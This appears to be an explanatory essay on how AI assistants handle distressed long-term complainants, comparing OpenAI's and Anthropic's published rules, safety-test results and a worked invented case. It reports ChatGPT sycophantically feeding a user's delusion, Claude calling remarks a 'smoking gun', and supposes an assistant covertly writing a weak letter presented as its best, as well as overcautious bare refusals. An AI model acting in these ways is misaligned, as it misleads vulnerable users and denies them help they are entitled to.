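Cases where an assistant talked someone out of a suspicion, or helped them confirm a true one, are much harder to find. They may be rare, but the studies would also miss them. If Claude had explained to a worried user why a printer was blinking, Sharma and colleagues would have graded the conversation "none" for distortion, the same grade they gave conversations in which nobody suspected anything. The user would also have had no reason to join a support group, hire a lawyer or send in a log.

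The well-known case of Allan Brooks comes close. Brooks, a Canadian whose lawsuit is among those listed in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), spent weeks in 2025 convinced that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. ChatGPT encouraged him throughout, even when he asked whether he was deluded. The New York Times reported that he then described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which told him that it was almost certainly not real. That helped him stop believing in it.

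Gemini had an advantage over ChatGPT because it had not spent weeks telling Brooks he was a genius, so it had no earlier statements to stay consistent with. A new ChatGPT conversation with no memory of the old ones might have worked too. Brooks also asked an open question about a claim that an outsider could assess.

A suspicion of surveillance is harder to check this way. A second assistant can say that a plot involving the neighbours, the insurer and the police is unlikely, but it can't see the car parked outside. It can suggest a record that would look different if the suspicion were true, such as the insurer's claim file or the list of devices signed in to an account. That helps only if the person decides beforehand what they would accept as an answer. In the Claude conversations about persecution, users had built explanations in which everything counted as proof. Someone who thinks that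 way may take an empty claim file as a sign that the insurer hid the footage.

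## Developers' rules and a worked case over several months

A developer's training partly determines how an assistant responds to someone who treats an empty file as proof of a cover-up. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document describing the behaviour they want. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's document as a formal framework for model behaviour. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's document directly shapes how Claude behaves and that the company wants all its other guidance to be consistent with it. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended.

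OpenAI changes its rules fairly often. Those described here come from the 27 October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, which extended the rules on self-harm to delusions and mania. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for teenagers in December 2025 and clarified in August 2026 how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The August change could matter to someone whose whole account rests on one disputed premise.

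### What the companies ask of their assistants

| | OpenAI | Askell and Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Facts should not change to suit the user's opinion, and white lies are not allowed | No empty validation, and no deliberately vague answers to placate someone |
| Ungrounded beliefs | Sympathise with the feeling without affirming or escalating the belief | Express no more confidence than the evidence supports |
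| Legal help | Give information, but leave definitive advice to a licensed professional | Speak frankly, like a friend with a lawyer's knowledge |
| Dependence | Support the user's ties to other people | Offer support while caring whether the person has other sources of it |
| Threats | Refuse to help once the user shows an intention to do something illegal | Refuse to help someone who is a clear risk to others |

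OpenAI ranks its rules by who may override them. Nobody can override the rules on delusions and real-world ties, but the rule against sycophancy ranks much lower, and a user can switch it off by asking explicitly. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user frustrated after a long conversation doesn't want to hear both sides. OpenAI approves of a reply that promises to frame things from the user's perspective from then on and explains how to get the same treatment in future conversations. After years of refusals, a complainant might well ask for this. They would then hear much less of the department's side, which may be what they most need to understand.

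OpenAI's main example of a delusion is a user who thinks newscasters can read their thoughts. In the approved reply to a user who seems calm, the assistant asks whether the newscasters have ever failed to mention what the user was thinking. If the user is distressed, the assistant says that people under stress sometimes have such experiences, and suggests talking to a clinician or someone they trust. These replies are reasonable for a belief that can't be true. But an agency could read a claimant's email, so an assistant that treats this suspicion as a symptom dismisses it before anyone has checked it.

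Another of OpenAI's examples fits complaints better. When a user asks why one company wants to buy another, the assistant should separate the reasons suggested in reports from its own guesses, and mention that neither company has confirmed a reason. An assistant could answer the same way when someone asks why an official ignored their letter.

The two companies worry about different mistakes in legal help. OpenAI wants a short disclaimer and a suggestion to see a professional, but it also counts a bare refusal to discuss the subject as a failure. Askell and Carlsmith list poor answers to legal questions "out of excessive caution" among the things that would make Claude less useful. They also warn that teaching Claude always to recommend professional help might make it care more about protecting itself from blame than about the person. Someone who has already been referred elsewhere by four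 offices may have little patience for a fifth referral. Either company's assistant should still be willing to help them find their appeal deadline, since that is information.

Askell and Carlsmith call vague answers meant to placate someone "epistemic cowardice". The warm form letters from ministers and royal households are probably examples of this.

Neither company's passages on legal help, ungrounded beliefs and dependence mention people whose complaints every office has closed. Both companies treat these as separate problems, but a complainant may bring all three in one message: a real legal dispute, a mistaken theory about who is behind it, and nobody else to talk to. The rules can then conflict. In conversations about mental health, OpenAI wants the assistant to help the user feel heard and never change the subject or end the conversation. But the befriending results suggest that changing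 the subject might be kinder after many evenings spent discussing the same refusal.

OpenAI's usage policies also prohibit spam. The company says that such misuse is hard to prevent through a model's behaviour, because it depends on what people do with the text afterwards. This also applies to a complaint letter, which looks the same whether the user sends it to one office or thirty.

### What the safety tests measure

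In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. Another AI model grades the replies. The main score is the share of replies that contain nothing OpenAI's policies disallow, according to a supplement to GPT-5's system card (a developer's report on a model's safety tests).

According to The Decoder, that month's update to ChatGPT raised compliance with OpenAI's rules from 27% to 92% on prompts related to psychosis, from 77% to 91% on suicide, and from 50% to 97% on emotional dependence. The article also says non-compliant replies fell by 65 to 80%, depending on the topic. That range doesn't match the compliance figures, which imply falls of 89%, 61% and 94%. The two sets of figures probably come from different samples of conversations.

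Later results are less uniform. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some respects at responding to people who talked about suicide and self-harm. It largely fixed this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that its own app adds to every conversation. A business that builds its own product on Claude writes its own instructions, so its users may not benefit. Anthropic reported that, on tests that included user wellbeing, Mythos 5.1 did about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It also reported that Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on similar tests.

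The most relevant result for veiled threats is OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol even when the danger came from the wider context rather than an explicit request. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a broader set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's rules as a whole.

A test for disallowed content can't show whether an assistant helped. Suppose an assistant politely drafts a hopeless letter for someone who still has three weeks to appeal, and never mentions the appeal. The reply contains nothing harmful and would probably pass.

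### A method and what it rests on

The evidence from clinics, complaint offices and experiments suggests eight steps.

| Step | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge distress without ruling on the facts | Ombudsman practice; in Nils and Rimé's experiment, sympathy comforted people briefly but left them as upset as before | Partly tested |
| Separate what the documents show from what the user infers | Complaint staff who define the issue, and clinicians who read the papers before judging | Professional practice |
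| Find remaining remedies and deadlines | Ordinary legal advice | Professional practice |
| Say what no body can grant | Ombudsmen, and the psychiatrists Mullen and Lester | Professional practice |
| Ask what the pursuit is costing | Mullen and Lester's approach to therapy | Professional practice |
| Draft one short document | Ombudsmen's requests for clear accounts in people's own words | Professional practice |
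| Agree in advance what would change the user's mind | Loosely adapted from Feeling Safe, in which patients tested their fears | Inference |
| Bring in a human adviser | Legal advice for difficult complainants, as Martin Thomas recommended to the Victorian inquiry | Professional practice |

The last column describes work done by people. No one has tested these steps with an AI assistant and a long-term complainant, so we can only infer that they apply to AI assistants.

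The order can change. An appeal that closes on Friday comes before a talk about costs, and any sign that someone is in danger comes before everything else. If the assistant asks about costs in the first five minutes, the question may sound like advice to give up.

### November: the first account

Denise is an invented version of the woman whose benefit stopped, and the rules of her benefits system are invented too. In March the department stopped her payments because its records showed she had moved. A review dated 12 June upheld the decision and did not mention her tenancy agreement. She had a month to appeal to a tribunal but wrote to the department again instead. In October the ombudsman closed her file. The tribunal may accept an appeal up to a year late if there is a good reason.

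One night in November she types two thousand words to an assistant. She writes that the department lied and the ombudsman is covering for it. She asks whether she is mad or this is corruption.

A poor reply would tell her that she isn't mad and has uncovered a pattern of institutional corruption. The assistant has heard one side and seen no documents, and she may quote its verdict in her next letter. Another poor reply would say that since the ombudsman has considered her case, it may be time to look for closure and perhaps see a counsellor. This sounds more responsible, but it is based on a guess that turns out to be wrong. A better one might read:

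> Eight months without that money sounds exhausting. I can't tell from here whether anyone acted corruptly. Could you paste the paragraphs of the June and October letters that give the reasons, without your name and reference number? I'd like to first check whether you can still appeal, because there may be a time limit.

The October letter says that the ombudsman could not examine the decision because she'd had a right of appeal. So nobody outside the department has considered where she lived. The assistant can tell her this and explain that the tribunal may still accept an appeal until 12 July next year. It should add that the tribunal could restore her payments but could not punish the official who stopped them. This will probably disappoint her, but it is better for her to know it in November than to find out after a hearing.

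The assistant waits until then to ask how the dispute has affected her. She has borrowed money from her sister and stopped going to choir. These answers matter later because they show who else is still in her life.

She doesn't want to apply for permission to appeal late because, she says, asking would mean admitting that she was in the wrong. The assistant can point out that she has to explain on the form why she is late but doesn't have to apologise, so she can apply without losing face. She says she will think about it.

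### January: the tenth letter

By January Denise has sent nine letters to the department, the ombudsman and a minister. The department has told her that it will file any further letters without replying unless they contain something new. She asks the assistant for a tenth, stronger letter.

The easiest reply would be four pages citing human rights law, with a note calling the result devastating. That would be a poor response, and so would a flat refusal to discuss the matter further, which to her would look like one more institution refusing to answer. The assistant could also write a deliberately weak letter and present it as its best work, which would be harder to notice. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) rules this out. If Claude helps only in part, it must make that clear, and it must tell users what it can't help with so that they can look for help elsewhere.

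In a better reply, the assistant tells her that her draft of the tenth letter makes the same three points as the ninth, and that the department will probably file it without answering. She can still apply for a late appeal, but every week of delay will be harder to explain. The assistant offers to spend the evening on that application, and to write the letter afterwards in five lines if she still wants it.

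She agrees. The assistant asks why she missed the deadline and uses her answer, without improving on it:

> Please accept this late appeal. The review decision is dated 12 June. I did not appeal by 12 July because I thought my letters to the department counted as an appeal. The department stopped my benefit because its records show that I moved, but I did not move. I enclose my tenancy agreement and council tax bill. Please decide where I was living and restore my payments.

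The application names the decision she is challenging, a detail that the Western Australian ombudsman's prompt for a first complaint would not have covered. The assistant suggests showing the application to an adviser at a local advice centre before she sends it. It explains that the adviser, unlike the assistant, can read the whole file, ring the tribunal and come to a hearing.

The adviser reads the original June letter and finds the appeal deadline printed on its second page. Denise had overlooked the deadline and had not pasted that page for the assistant. She and the adviser add a sentence to her application admitting the oversight. The admission weakens the application, but the tribunal would have seen the page anyway, and without the admission it would have had reason to doubt everything else she wrote. The assistant had checked only the paragraphs she gave it, and it should have asked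 for the rest of the letter.

### March: the email

In March the department sends the tribunal a response mentioning that Denise stayed with a relative in Leeds over the winter. She is sure that she told only her sister, by email, and concludes that the department reads her messages. She thinks the ombudsman gave the department her password. She wants the assistant to confirm this and write to the police.

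The assistant could call the Leeds remark a smoking gun, as Claude did with some users in December 2025. It could also follow OpenAI's newscaster example and suggest that stress may be behind the idea. Either reply would skip the question of how the department knew. A better one starts by sorting what she has written:

| Statement | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The department's response mentions a relative in Leeds | The document itself |
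| Denise emailed her sister about Leeds | The email, if she still has it |
| She told nobody else | Her memory, which she can check against her letters |
| The department read the email | An inference from the first three |
| The ombudsman passed on her password | Nothing so far |

The assistant then suggests that she search her own letters for the word "Leeds", look at the list of devices signed in to her email account, and ask the department what information it holds about her and where it came from.

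Before she looks, the assistant asks what each result would mean to her. She says that if the word appears in one of her letters, she would accept that as the explanation. A list with no unfamiliar devices would not make her less worried, because she thinks the department would know how to hide. The list is still worth checking for an intruder, but she should not expect a clean one to reassure her. The assistant should also say beforehand that an unfamiliar device, or a page in the department's file quoting her email, would make it take the suspicion more seriously. An unfamiliar device would still be more likely to belong to someone she knows than to the department, and if she were afraid of that person, she should get advice before removing it.

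Letter eight, which Denise sent in late December, turns out to end with a copy of the email to her sister, pasted in by mistake. Denise accepts that this is how the department knew about Leeds. She still thinks the department is hiding something, and the assistant doesn't argue, because they had agreed on one test for one claim and she kept to the agreement.

If the search had found nothing, the honest answer would have been that nobody yet knew how the department found out, and the next step would have been the request for her file. A department can learn things from landlords, other agencies or a relative on the phone, so an unexplained detail is weak evidence that anyone read her email.

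### April: the last refusal

In April the tribunal declines to accept the late appeal, because the June letter had stated the deadline. At two in the morning Denise asks for a letter to the judge. She adds that by the time anyone reads it, she won't be a problem for them any more.

The worst thing the assistant could do is write a good letter and leave out the remark. OpenAI tells its models to treat indirect statements like hers as seriously as explicit ones when the context suggests a real risk. Whatever instructions a business has given it, Claude must refer people to emergency services or offer basic safety information when a life is at risk, according to Anthropic. But a list of telephone numbers followed by silence would be poor too, because she has just received another refusal and may have nobody else awake to talk to. A better reply puts the letter aside:

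> The letter can wait until morning. You wrote that you won't be a problem for them any more. Are you thinking about killing yourself? If you might act on it tonight, please call the emergency number now. If you're not sure, could you ring your sister while we're talking? I can help you work out what to tell her.

The assistant should also give her the number of a crisis line in her country and stay with the subject until she has answered.

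Suppose she had written instead that she knows where the official who signed the June letter parks her car. The assistant should tell her that this reads as a threat, even if she didn't mean it as one, and ask whether she is thinking of hurting the official. OpenAI doesn't want models to question users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse, but here the assistant asks because someone may be in danger. Whatever she answers, it won't put the remark in a letter or help her find the official. It also shouldn't claim to be calling the police. OpenAI treats such a claim as overstepping in a different example, about a stranger outside a user's home, and an ordinary chat assistant usually couldn't make the call anyway.

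A few days later, when Denise is safe and has talked to her sister, she and the assistant can look at what she can still do. Under the invented rules, she can make a new claim with the same tenancy agreement. If it succeeds, she will receive payments from April onwards. She is very unlikely to recover the money for the previous year, and the assistant should tell her so plainly. The adviser at the advice centre can check whether the tribunal's refusal contains a legal error that would justify a challenge. If it doesn't, a one-page history of the dispute, with the tenancy agreement attached, might let her keep a true record without having to send it to anyone.

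### Whether to refuse another draft

The argument for refusing is that a draft has consequences even when the assistant expresses doubts about it. The user waits another month for an answer, an official spends another hour reading, and the dispute continues. OpenAI gives a somewhat relevant example in which a user who has previously talked about saving for a home asks for a resignation letter to send the next day. OpenAI approves of a reply that raises the conflict between resigning and saving before writing anything, and counts simply writing the letter as a failure.

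But the user has the right to complain, and the assistant has read only what the user pasted. Gustl Mollath's letters were confused, yet he was right about the bank's transfers. Refusal would also do the most harm to people who can't write a letter without help. A more confident user could open a different assistant, which might know nothing about the late appeal. OpenAI wants the assistant to respect the user's decision once the user has understood the concern. Askell and Carlsmith take a similar view of choices within a person's own life.

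The disagreement is mainly about who is harmed. One five-line letter does little harm to an office that will file it unread, so the better reason for refusing is the harm to the user, but adults can normally choose to waste their own time. Threats, invented facts and groundless accusations of crime against a named official are different because they can hurt other people, and Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to help with defamatory claims about real people. For other letters, it seems better for the assistant to object once and then write a short version. The case for refusing is stronger if the assistant can send letters by itself, because a user could then file a hundred complaints without deciding to send any particular one.

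### Whether to remember the user's history

In a single conversation, Denise might sound tired but reasonable. Someone who read all the conversations in order would notice that she began by complaining about one department, then accused the ombudsman, and then came to believe that they were sharing her password. An assistant without memory can't detect this change. The assistant in OpenAI's resignation example also needs memory to know about the user's savings. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT drops part of a conversation that grows too long, and the user may not know which parts are still available to the model. In a dispute that has run for months, it could lose the June letter.

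Privacy is a serious objection to memory for a person who already fears that somebody is reading her email. She might not want a company to keep notes on her state of mind, and an opponent in a lawsuit might ask a court for them. A stored comment such as "suspicious of officials" could influence every later answer, much as the word "vexatious" on a paper file influences the officials who read it. Memory can also preserve the assistant's errors.

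Much of this conflict disappears if the user keeps the record and it contains facts instead of judgements. A dated list of letters, decisions and deadlines would show that Denise had written nine times in a few months, without judging her. She could read it, correct it or delete it. This would not always be enough, because a person whose suspicions are growing may leave out the entries that show it. The assistant could ask permission to keep its own list of the people she blames and to mention when it gets longer. If she refuses, it should not keep the list. It can still respond to danger in the current conversation, which requires no memory.

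### Whether to tell anyone about a threat

In 2025 OpenAI said that when it detects a user planning to harm others, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, the company may report it to the police. At that time it did not report people at risk of harming only themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

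The argument for reporting threats against others is that the people at risk can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about. An official whose car someone has been watching, for example, would want to know. Clear threats came before several of the attacks that Mullen and Lester knew of.

But threats are hard to recognise in text, and the AI model that searched the logs of people who reported harm wrongly flagged many messages as violent. Even a correctly flagged message shows only that somebody had violent thoughts, and most such people may never act on them. Users who learn that a remark can lead to a police visit may also stop making such remarks to anyone, including the assistant that might have talked them out of violence. Banning a user is also dangerous when the assistant is their only listener, because it leaves them with nobody to talk to just after they have spoken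 of violence.

If a user's threat includes a specific person, a method and a time, that should weigh heavily in favour of telling someone. Denise's remark about the car includes a specific person and perhaps part of a method, so a trained person should probably look at it. A general wish that the department would burn down usually wouldn't justify calling the police. The decision is harder with suicide, because confidentiality may be what allows a person to mention it at all, but if they have no one else to talk to, no one else will know. Services could let users choose someone in advance for the service to contact in an emergency. That would help Denise, who has a sister, more than it would help people who have no friends or family left.

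Whatever a company decides, its assistant should not promise that a conversation is confidential when employees may read it. If Denise asked in March whether anyone could read what she typed, "no" would be a false answer under OpenAI's 2025 policy, and finding that out later would give her a good reason to distrust the assistant too.
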